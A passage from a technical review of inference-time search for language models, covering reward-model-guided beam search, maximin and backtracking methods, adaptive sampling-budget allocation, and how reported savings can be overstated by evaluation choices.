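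Two of the assumptions limit how far this applies to real systems. A prefix counts as viable even if the base model would complete it correctly only once in a million attempts. For a model that often notices and corrects its own mistakes, almost every prefix is viable in this sense, so viability matters less than how much a bad choice lowers the success rate.

Joo and Klabjan also assume that scoring errors never grow as a solution gets longer, citing earlier work by Cinquin and colleagues. But *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) concludes that process reward models become less reliable with depth. How scoring errors change with length may differ between long mathematical solutions and the 128-token replies that Quamar and colleagues measured. Where scores get worse as a response grows, front-loading has an advantage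 because it makes most of its selections while the scores are still good.

### Whether more candidates help

In the example, going from 8 candidates to 64 doubles the risk of a wrong choice if the number of viable candidates stays at one, but cuts it by three-quarters if that number grows to eight. It usually grows, because independent draws from the same prefix keep the viable share constant on average. More draws also make it more likely that at least one candidate is viable. If one draw in eight is viable on average, a set of eight draws has no viable candidate 34% of the time, while a set of 64 almost always has at least one.

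Joo and Klabjan correctly warn that a larger pool also brings more non-viable outliers, but their noise assumption alone cannot make extra independent draws harmful at a given step. If errors are normal with equal spread, and every viable candidate deserves a higher score than every non-viable one, then candidates with higher scores are always more likely to be viable. Gui and colleagues' result on calibration curves then implies that choosing the highest-scoring candidate from more draws never lowers the chance of picking a viable one.

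Adding candidates can do harm when the number of viable ones doesn't grow in proportion. This can happen when a search widens by including options that are less likely under the base model. ARGS, for example, searches over the k most likely next tokens, so a larger k adds tokens with lower and lower probability under the base model.

Adding candidates can also do harm when the reward model makes the same error on every response of a certain kind. If it always overrates a certain wrong formula by a wide margin, a larger set of candidates is more likely to include one that uses the formula, just as drawing more samples makes rare failures more frequent in best-of-n. Additional viable candidates give little protection, because the reward model will usually still score the one with the wrong formula higher.

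### Keeping prefixes that differ

The remedy that Joo and Klabjan propose, *maximin search*, addresses shared errors. It changes only the rule for choosing which m prefixes survive a step. Ordinary beam search takes the m highest scores, while maximin search picks the set that maximises

Σᵢ sᵢ − B √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ),

where sᵢ is the score of prefix i, and Kᵢⱼ measures how similar prefixes i and j are, from near 0 for unrelated ones to 1 for identical ones. The second sum runs over all pairs in the set, including each prefix with itself. The program calculates similarity from the process reward model's internal representation of each prefix.

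The penalty follows from assuming that similar prefixes have similar scoring errors. If B limits the overall size of the error pattern, the reward model can have overestimated the set's total value by at most B √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ). Maximin search therefore picks the set with the highest worst-case total value.

Suppose the search keeps two of three prefixes. Two are near-copies that score 0.90 and 0.88, and the third takes a different approach and scores 0.70. With B = 0.5, the two copies get 1.78 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.78. The higher-scoring copy and the third prefix get 1.60 − 0.5 × 1.41 = 0.89, so the search keeps both approaches. If B is below about 0.31, it keeps the two copies, as beam search would.

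Joo and Klabjan tested maximin search with two small base models, a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model, and budgets of 16 and 64 parallel solutions. The table gives their accuracy figures, averaged over both base models and both budgets.

| Problems | Best-of-n | Beam search with the same scorer | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school (GSM8K) | 88.7% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| Competition (MATH-500) | 70.3% | 69.7% | 72.4% |
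| AIME 2024 contest | 11.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| AIME 2025 contest | 9.7% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

They report average relative improvements of 17% to 35% over ordinary guided beam search and the best result in 14 of 16 settings, though four of those are ties. Recalculating from the published accuracies gives average relative gains of 3% to 28% for the four combinations of model and budget. The overall average is 17%, or about two percentage points.

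Most of the relative gain comes from the contest sets, which have 30 problems each. For one model, accuracy on the 2024 contest roughly doubled, from 4.4% to 8.9%, but that is only between one and two more problems solved. The gain of nearly three points on the 500 competition problems is better evidence. Maximin search adds only 0.27% to the running time at the smaller budget.

The researchers also tested both methods on 100 competition problems after adding independent random errors to the scores. With a standard deviation of 1, guided beam search fell from 71 problems solved to 62, and maximin search from 74 to 73. With a standard deviation of 3, they fell to 59 and 70. This suggests that maximin search's benefit comes from tolerating scoring errors. The paper gives these changes only as percentages, and the counts here are the only whole numbers that fit them, but elsewhere it reports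 starting points of 76 and 79.

Maximin search with very noisy scores solved about as many problems as beam search with the original scores. Keeping varied prefixes seems to have contributed more than the scores did. However, 100 problems are too few to settle this, and the penalty isn't designed to handle independent noise.

### Guided search against independent sampling

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared guided beam search with independent sampling as the number of completed solutions grew. They trained two kinds of scorer. An *outcome value model* predicts whether a prefix will lead to a correct answer, and a *step-level model* judges whether each step is correct. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

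The table shows how many percentage points guided search gained or lost in coverage relative to independent sampling. The base model is DeepSeekMath, with 7 billion parameters, and the problems come from competition mathematics, where level 5 is the hardest.

| Problems | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 solutions | Step-level model, 1 solution | Step-level model, 32 solutions |
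|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Guided search wins in every comparison with one solution but loses in all of them with 32. The losses tend to grow with difficulty, and at a given difficulty level they are larger when the training data excluded that level. On grade-school problems, the losses are only about 5 to 10 points. Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy labels in a public data set contributed to the step-level model's poor results.

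The methods are compared at equal numbers of completed solutions, not equal compute. Guided search drew eight candidate steps for every surviving prefix, so it generated roughly eight times as many tokens. With one solution, it therefore beat a single attempt that used about an eighth of the tokens. Its losses at 32 solutions would be larger at equal compute.

Coverage also favours independent sampling because 32 independent attempts are likely to differ more than 32 survivors of a search, some of which share a parent. Higher coverage may bring little extra accuracy, as in Zuo and Zhu's tests.

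To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues completed each prefix several times and counted it as viable if any completion was correct. In searches with 64 candidates and eight survivors, the outcome value model caused 77% to 89% of the failures by dropping every viable prefix. In the rest, the base model produced no viable candidate. These labels are rough because a lucky guess makes a bad prefix look viable, and a prefix with a 5% success rate has a 44% chance of producing no correct completion in 16 attempts.

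Failures were most common where viable candidates were rare, as in the example with one in 64. The researchers also increased the number of first-step candidates to as many as 256. More problems then had a viable candidate, but how often the scorer kept one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. Independent normal errors cannot explain a fall, which suggests that many candidates share scoring errors.

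Yu and colleagues found further evidence of this by drawing the survivors at random, with probabilities that rose with the score, instead of taking the top eight. At their highest setting, a candidate scored 1 is only about 11% more likely to survive than one scored 0. This nearly random choice kept at least one viable prefix more often than taking the top eight did, by 6.1 percentage points on competition problems and 11.2 on the levels left out of training. They measured single selection steps, so the accuracy of a whole search might improve less.

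Cinquin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about more elaborate searches. They tested tree searches on 23 mathematical reasoning problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and its matching process reward model. None beat best-of-n, despite using more compute. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly updates its estimate of each branch as it explores, were the most effective of the tree searches. They attribute the result to scores that estimate the value of unfinished solutions poorly and don't generalize well to unfamiliar problems. Best-of-n avoids much of this problem because it scores only complete solutions.

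### Why exact scores are not enough

Better scorers would reduce these failures, but beam search can drop the best prefix even when every score is exact. An exact score usually means the average final reward over the base model's completions of that prefix. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) construct a case in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* where this average misleads the search.

In a small example, a response is a string of 20 digits, each 0 or 1, and the base model picks every digit at random. Any string that starts with 1 has a reward of 1/512. A string that starts with 0 has a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. The probability that a random completion ends in ten 0s is 1/1,024, so strings that start with 0 have an average reward of 1/1,024, half that of strings that start with 1.

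Beam search therefore prefers strings that start with 1. With a width of up to 512, by the tenth digit it has dropped every string that starts with 0, and it ends with a reward of 1/512. A search that kept one of those strings could have reached a reward of 1 with certainty, because the exact scores identify the right digit at each step from the eleventh digit on.

Researchers usually train process reward models by averaging the rewards of completions sampled from each prefix. This average estimates how well the base model would do without help, but the search needs an estimate of how well it could do with further guidance. If each prefix's score were the reward of its best possible completion, even a beam of width one would find the best response, but averaging sampled completions can't estimate that score.

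Sampling can do better here than maximising. A method that samples each response with probability proportional to its base-model probability times its reward would get the full reward of 1 on a third of its attempts.

### Going back to an earlier prefix

Rohatgi and colleagues aim for this kind of sampling and show that small scoring errors can still distort it if the search only moves forward. In one example, the base model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and any string without a c is equally good. The scorer is exact except that it overrates prefixes ending in a by a small fraction, so the sampler writes slightly too many a's. A 10% error is barely noticeable over 100 letters, but over 10,000 letters the distribution of the sampler's strings has almost no overlap with the intended one. Every string is still good, so the error reduces variety without lowering quality.

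The method, VGB, stays where it is half the time, which the proofs require. Otherwise, it either extends the current prefix or removes its last block. The weight of each possible extension is its probability under the base model times its score, and the weight of removing the last block is the score of the current prefix.

With exact scores, the weights of all extensions add up to the score of the current prefix, so the program is equally likely to move forward or go back. Errors shift these odds in a useful direction. Suppose a prefix has a score of 0.6, but its two equally likely extensions score 0.1 and 0.3. The extensions have a total weight of 0.2, compared with 0.6 for going back, so the program goes back in three of every four moves. Forward-only search would continue from the overrated prefix whatever its extensions scored.

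Backtracking also helps when a score reveals a mistake one step late. VGB can then remove the faulty block, whereas blockwise selection has to keep it.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB comes as close as desired to the intended distribution if every partial score is within a constant factor of the exact average and complete responses get exact scores. Errors then no longer compound with length, but the improved version of VGB needs on the order of H² steps for a response of H blocks, while a forward-only search takes H. Exact final scores are also a strong requirement for tasks without a checker. If a learned reward model scores the complete responses, its errors remain in the result.

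The experiments are small. In one, a model trained from scratch completed strings of balanced brackets, and VGB combined accuracy and variety better than blockwise best-of-n did with a similar number of calls to the base model. In another, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the intended mix of lengths more closely than forward-only sampling did, but it was no better at matching the mix of data types. Rohatgi and colleagues say that most of these benefits required more computation.

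### Where guided search wins

Guided search helps most when many steps must all go right and the scorer can judge each one as the base model writes it. Suppose half of all continuations are acceptable at each of 20 steps. An unguided response gets every step right about once in a million attempts, while a search with an accurate scorer needs about two draws per step, or 40 in all. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this gap can grow exponentially with length. A search with a 29% chance of choosing wrongly at each step would get all 20 steps right about once in a thousand attempts, which is still far more often than unguided sampling.

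If the base model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, there is much less to gain from guided search. Sixty-four independent attempts then include a correct solution 99.9% of the time, and the remaining task is to recognise it. Guided search can barely raise that figure and may lower it by dropping good prefixes, though it may still save tokens.

The results partly fit this picture. Snell and colleagues, and later Liu and colleagues, found that beam search did best with smaller base models on fairly hard problems. Joo and Klabjan found that, with 64 parallel solutions, ordinary guided beam search beat best-of-n on all four problem sets for the Phi model, by 0.6 to 3.4 points. It did not beat best-of-n on any of them for the Qwen model, which solved far more competition problems without search. On the hardest problems, however, the scorers also get worse. Yu and colleagues found smaller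 gains at level 5 than at levels 2 to 4, even with a single completed solution.

Outside mathematics, a moderately reliable score may be enough. Quamar and colleagues found that uniform blockwise search beat best-of-30 on the harmlessness prompts, although first-block scores had a correlation of only 0.51 with final scores. Many openings can lead to an acceptable reply, so choosing a poor one rarely rules out a good reply. In mathematics, only one or two of dozens of candidate first steps may be workable, so the same scoring error can make the search fail.

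## How to tell a real saving from an apparent one

Studies of adaptive allocation use different baselines, count different costs and measure quality in different ways, so their savings are hard to compare. A reported saving is convincing when it passes four tests:

- The yardstick is not the reward that the search maximised.
- The costs include scoring, trial samples and waiting time as well as generated text.
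- The baseline differs from the new method only in how it allocates samples.
- The samples that determine an allocation do not also score it.

### The yardstick

A rise in the searched reward, the only gain that Raman and colleagues measured for AdaBoN, may come partly from selecting overrated responses.

A separate judge model reduces this risk, but it has its own biases, and its results depend on how researchers count ties. Quamar and colleagues made GPT-4.1 pick a winner every time in their main comparisons, but when they tested AdaSearch's decay rates, they reported the combined share of wins and ties, which peaked at 96%. That measure is not comparable with a win rate, because two identical methods could score 100% on it.

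Verified correctness is the strongest measure for tasks with checkable answers, but the researcher must verify the answers that the system returns. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) used stored attempts at competition mathematics to simulate search with perfect and imperfect checkers. An adaptive rule favoured problems that a related model had often solved. With a perfect checker, it solved 11.1 percentage points more of the problems than a rule that tried unsolved problems in turn. When the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers, the advantage fell to 0.6 points.

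Sixteen attempts at a problem the model cannot solve then have a 56% chance of producing at least one wrong answer that the checker accepts. A researcher who counted accepted answers would record that problem as solved. Learned reward models can be much less accurate than this checker. On graduate-level science questions that the base model rarely solved, nine reward models separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance.

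### The full cost

Counting samples leaves out the reward model's computation and the extra waiting time of methods that draw samples one at a time, such as the stopping rule of Kalayci and colleagues.

Trial samples belong in the budget too, as in AdaBoN. In the language-model simulations, Bae also tried estimating difficulty from 16 attempts by a smaller model. When the budget included those attempts, the adaptive rule's solve rate was 1.7 to 4.2 points lower than the rate from taking unsolved problems in turn.

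Using past results on the same problems takes no extra computation if a developer has already run those problems, as when each new version of a model takes the same test. But the data set behind Bae's main results holds 10,000 attempts per problem, compared with a budget of 16, so a real system may have much weaker records, and a new user prompt has none. Substitutes that take less computation, such as difficulty ratings by strong language models, gained at most 1.7 points on the hardest problems with a budget of 16.

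Counting tokens instead of samples can make a saving look smaller or larger. Hard prompts usually produce longer responses, so moving samples to them can reduce the saving in tokens. Bae's rule moved samples towards solvable problems, where correct answers tended to be short, and its advantage rose from 11.1 to 13.2 points when longer attempts used more of the budget.

### A baseline that isolates the allocation

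Many comparisons change something else along with the allocation. Most of AdaSearch's gain over best-of-n, for instance, came from selecting block by block, which uniform blockwise search also does.

If a checker can confirm success, an adaptive method can stop working on solved problems, while uniform allocation keeps making attempts at them. Part of any gain over uniform allocation therefore comes from stopping. The fairer baseline is *round-robin*, which makes one attempt at each unsolved problem in turn. Zuo and Zhu's basic algorithm is itself a round-robin rule, so its advantage over uniform allocation doesn't show that it identifies the more promising unsolved problems.

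When attempts are independent and use equal compute, and the checker is perfect, round-robin is the best policy unless something distinguishes the problems in advance. Bae tested a common alternative, which samples each problem until it succeeds or reaches a cap that grows with difficulty. This rule never beat round-robin, and it solved 4.4 percentage points fewer of the formal proofs. A rule that used a related model's past results beat round-robin, raising the share of problems solved by the smallest model from 14.1% to 26.6%.

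### When luck looks like difficulty

Suppose the base model has a 10% chance of solving each of two prompts, A and B, in one attempt. A researcher stores ten responses to each prompt and happens to find no correct responses to A and two to B. The measured success rates are then zero for A and 20% for B, so giving all of the next ten samples to B seems best.

| Samples for A and B | Expected successes, using the measured rates | Expected successes, using the true rates |
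|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 0 and 10 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

The new allocation appears to gain 33% when scored on the stored responses, but it actually loses 20%. Such cases are common, since exactly one of the two prompts has no correct stored response 45% of the time. Averaged over all possible outcomes, picking the split that looks best appears to raise expected successes by about 15% but actually lowers them by about 9%. Scoring the allocation on fresh responses would reveal the loss.

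In *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain*, Bae (2026) looked for this effect in neural routing solvers. These networks construct many tours through a set of points and keep the shortest, so they work like best-of-n with tour length as the score. Bae used three solvers and 50 maps of 100 randomly placed points, with 800 stored tours per map and an average budget of 100. The gain is the percentage by which reallocation reduces the total *gap*, the excess length over near-optimal reference tours.

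To estimate how each map responds to a larger budget, Bae shuffled its stored tours 200 times and averaged the best length found after k tours. Bae then used these curves both to choose an allocation with the greedy rule and to score it, which gave an apparent gain of over 2% for every solver. When Bae chose the allocation using half of the tours and scored it on the other half, the gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Bae concluded that reallocation had no detectable benefit on such maps.

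That conclusion was wrong and was corrected in November 2026. Bae (2026), in *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?*, recalculated the curves exactly. The solvers generate these 800 tours by a fixed procedure, so the pool is complete and the exact calculation gives the true gain.

| Solver | Same curves choose and score | One half chooses, the other scores | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
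| Attention Model | 2.6% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Sym-NCO | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Between 30% and 56% of the apparent gain was therefore noise. This noise came from using only 200 random orders, which left small bumps in the curves that the greedy rule exploited. Splitting the tours caused the opposite error because a curve based on 400 tours differs from the curve for all 800.

The exact calculation averages over every possible group of k samples. For m stored rewards sorted from lowest to highest, x₁ to xₘ, the expected best of k is

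Σⱼ [C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(m, k)] xⱼ, for j = k to m,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With stored rewards of 1, 2 and 6, the three possible pairs have maxima of 2, 6 and 6, so the expected best of two is 4.67.

Exact counting removes the noise from shuffling, but not the luck of which samples are in the pool, so it would not have helped in the two-prompt example. To measure the remaining error, Bae simulated pools of 800 random tours per map. Choosing and scoring on the same exact curves overstated the gain by an average of 0.16 percentage points, while splitting the pool understated it by 0.47. With 40 copies of the same map, where the true gain is zero, the exact method still showed average gains of 0.15% to 0.52%.

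Reusing samples to score the allocation can be acceptable when the pool is several times larger than the budget per prompt, although gains below about 1% remain doubtful. With small pools, researchers need fresh samples.

### When reallocation paid for routing solvers

Reallocation helped much more when half of the maps had points clustered around four centres, which made those maps unlike the solvers' training data. In the first paper, Bae fixed the main tests in advance and drew new maps. The gain was between 11% and 14% for the Attention Model and Sym-NCO, whether the allocation was scored on the same tours or on separate ones. It was close to zero for POMO, which did only moderately worse on clustered maps than on ordinary ones.

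A rule that gave each clustered map 20 times as many tours as an ordinary one achieved about two-thirds of the Attention Model's gain. Only the remaining third therefore required information about individual maps.

These gains assume that each map's curve is known without using any of the budget to estimate it. When Bae counted 20 trial tours per map against the budget and allocated the rest according to how much the trial tours' lengths varied, the gains fell to 3.4% and 4.6%. The later paper has a better rule, which fits a curve to the trial results and extrapolates it. On a larger set of mixed maps, this rule achieved about 90% of the best possible gain, even with the trial tours counted against the budget. But it made POMO's gap 1.35% larger, because it treated small chance differences as real.

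The spread of difficulty within a set of maps predicted the gain, but average difficulty was not a reliable predictor. Sets that were harder because of clustering gained more, while sets that were harder because the maps were larger gained less.

A local search called 2-opt, which takes about three milliseconds, was far more effective than any reallocation. It repeatedly replaces two links of a tour with two shorter ones. Reallocation reduced the Attention Model's average gap from 28.2% to 24.3%, whereas applying 2-opt to the best tour from an equal split reduced it to 2.5%. Using both gave a gap of 2.8%, slightly worse than 2-opt alone.

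### What carries over to language models

Any study that estimates gains from stored responses can mistake luck for difficulty. This risk is smaller when researchers run a complete allocation method and score the responses it returns. If AdaBoN overestimates a prompt's potential, for example, it wastes samples and its win rate falls. AdaBoN's survival-time measure has a different flaw, because the two allocations share draws under the printed definition.

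Tuning a method on its test problems also breaks this rule. In the language-model study, Bae combined a related model's past results with a general estimate for all problems. Relying fully on past results gained 2.9 points over round-robin on one set of hard problems but lost points on an easy set. Choosing the weight between past results and the general estimate after seeing the results kept 2.4 points of the gain, while choosing it by cross-validation kept 1.6. Snell and colleagues avoided this problem by using two-fold cross-validation when they matched search methods to difficulty levels.

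The advice to extrapolate the gain also seems to apply here. AdaBoN extrapolates by simulating further draws, and it too did better than a rule that allocated samples by the variation in trial scores.

Neither the size of the gains nor the rule about average difficulty carries over. A longer search can almost always shorten a tour slightly, but extra attempts at a problem the model can't solve achieve nothing. With an average of 16 attempts per problem and known success rates, the best allocation solved 0.2 to 8.4 percentage points more problems than an equal split.

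The share of this gain that a rule achieved depended strongly on average difficulty. The budget formula from *Know What You Don't Know* achieved at least half of the gain where an equal split would give an average of four or more correct responses per problem. Where an equal split would give 1.5 or fewer, the formula achieved at most 13% of the gain, because it gave too much of the budget to nearly hopeless problems.

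Routing also avoids the problem of a bad yardstick, because a computer can measure a tour's length exactly.

### Estimating true quality at many values of n

Counting groups of samples can also show how good best-of-n really is at different values of n. Testing nine values directly would require the true quality of up to nine selected responses per prompt. Schweisthal and colleagues need it for only one ordinary response, along with a pool of other responses that the reward model has scored. Their estimator has three steps:

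1. A separate model makes a rough prediction of the true quality of each response.
2. For each n, the program averages the predicted quality of the highest-scoring response over all groups of n in the pool. It uses a counting formula instead of listing the groups.
3. The program corrects this average with the one response whose true quality is known. It multiplies the prediction error on that response by a weight that reflects how much more often best-of-n returns it than the base model does.

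If Pₙ is the average from the second step, y the known quality, ŷ its prediction, and u the response's score percentile written as a fraction, the estimate for one prompt is approximately

Pₙ + n uⁿ⁻¹ (y − ŷ).

Averaging over prompts gives the estimated quality of best-of-n. The correction cancels the predictor's errors on average, so the predictor doesn't have to be accurate. In one artificial test at n = 256, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions alone were off by 0.369 on average and the corrected estimate by 0.003.

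The estimates are less precise at large n because a few responses determine the result. A response at the 90th percentile has a weight of about 2.9 at n = 4 but almost zero at n = 256, where one at the 99.9th percentile has a weight of about 198. On grade-school mathematics at n = 256, the average signed error was below one percentage point, but single estimates were typically off by 4 to 10 points. The 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 90% of the time.

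Developers can use these estimates to choose n, but taking the n with the highest estimate favours lucky estimates, just as the greedy rule favours lucky prompts. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore recommend their more cautious rule, Safe Improvement. They chose n using 3,973 questions and measured its accuracy on 1,319 others, so the score was independent of the choice.

A version without the predictor, combined with Safe Improvement, made a harmful choice for Qwen with the older reward model in 1% of trials, compared with 14% for the full estimator. But its caution reduced the gain for Gemma with the better reward model from 20.6 points to 16.2.

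### Reported gains side by side

"Searched reward" in the table means the score from the reward model that guided the search.

| Method | Baseline | Cost unit | Yardstick | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | Uniform allocation | Samples, without training | Verified correctness | Same quality with 25% to 50% fewer samples |
| Damani and colleagues, conversation | Uniform allocation | Samples, without training | Searched reward | Same reward with 0% to 10% fewer samples |
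| AdaBoN, Raman and colleagues | Uniform allocation | Samples, including the trial | Searched reward | Median batch win rates of 0.49 to 0.62 |
| Zuo and Zhu, mathematics | Uniform allocation | Samples | Verified correctness | Coverage up 11.1 points; accuracy up 1.4 to 2.5 points |
| Nguyen | Uniform allocation | Samples, including the trial | Verified correctness | Accuracy up 2.3 points at four samples per question |
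| Past results, Bae | Round-robin | Attempts, without past runs | Verified correctness | Share solved up from 14% to 27% on the hardest set |
| Kalayci and colleagues | Fixed budget for each prompt | Samples, drawn in sequence | Searched reward | 15% to 35% fewer samples |
| BEACON, Wan and colleagues | Best-of-32 | Samples | Verified correctness | 54.0% with 6.5 samples, against 55.2% |
| Speculative rejection, Sun and colleagues | Best-of-n on many processors | Processors, at similar speed | Searched reward | One processor matched 16 to 32 |
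| AdaSearch, Quamar and colleagues | Uniform blockwise search | Generated tokens | Judge model | Win rate up 1.5 points on average |
| TreeBoN, Qiu and colleagues | Best-of-128 with another scorer | Generated tokens | Judge model | Won 55% to 65% of comparisons |
| CARDS, Li and colleagues | Best-of-20 | Generated tokens | Judge model | About a third of the tokens, with a higher score |
| DORA, Wang and colleagues | REBASE | Compute, including scoring | Verified correctness | 68.7% against 67.4%, with less than a third of the compute |
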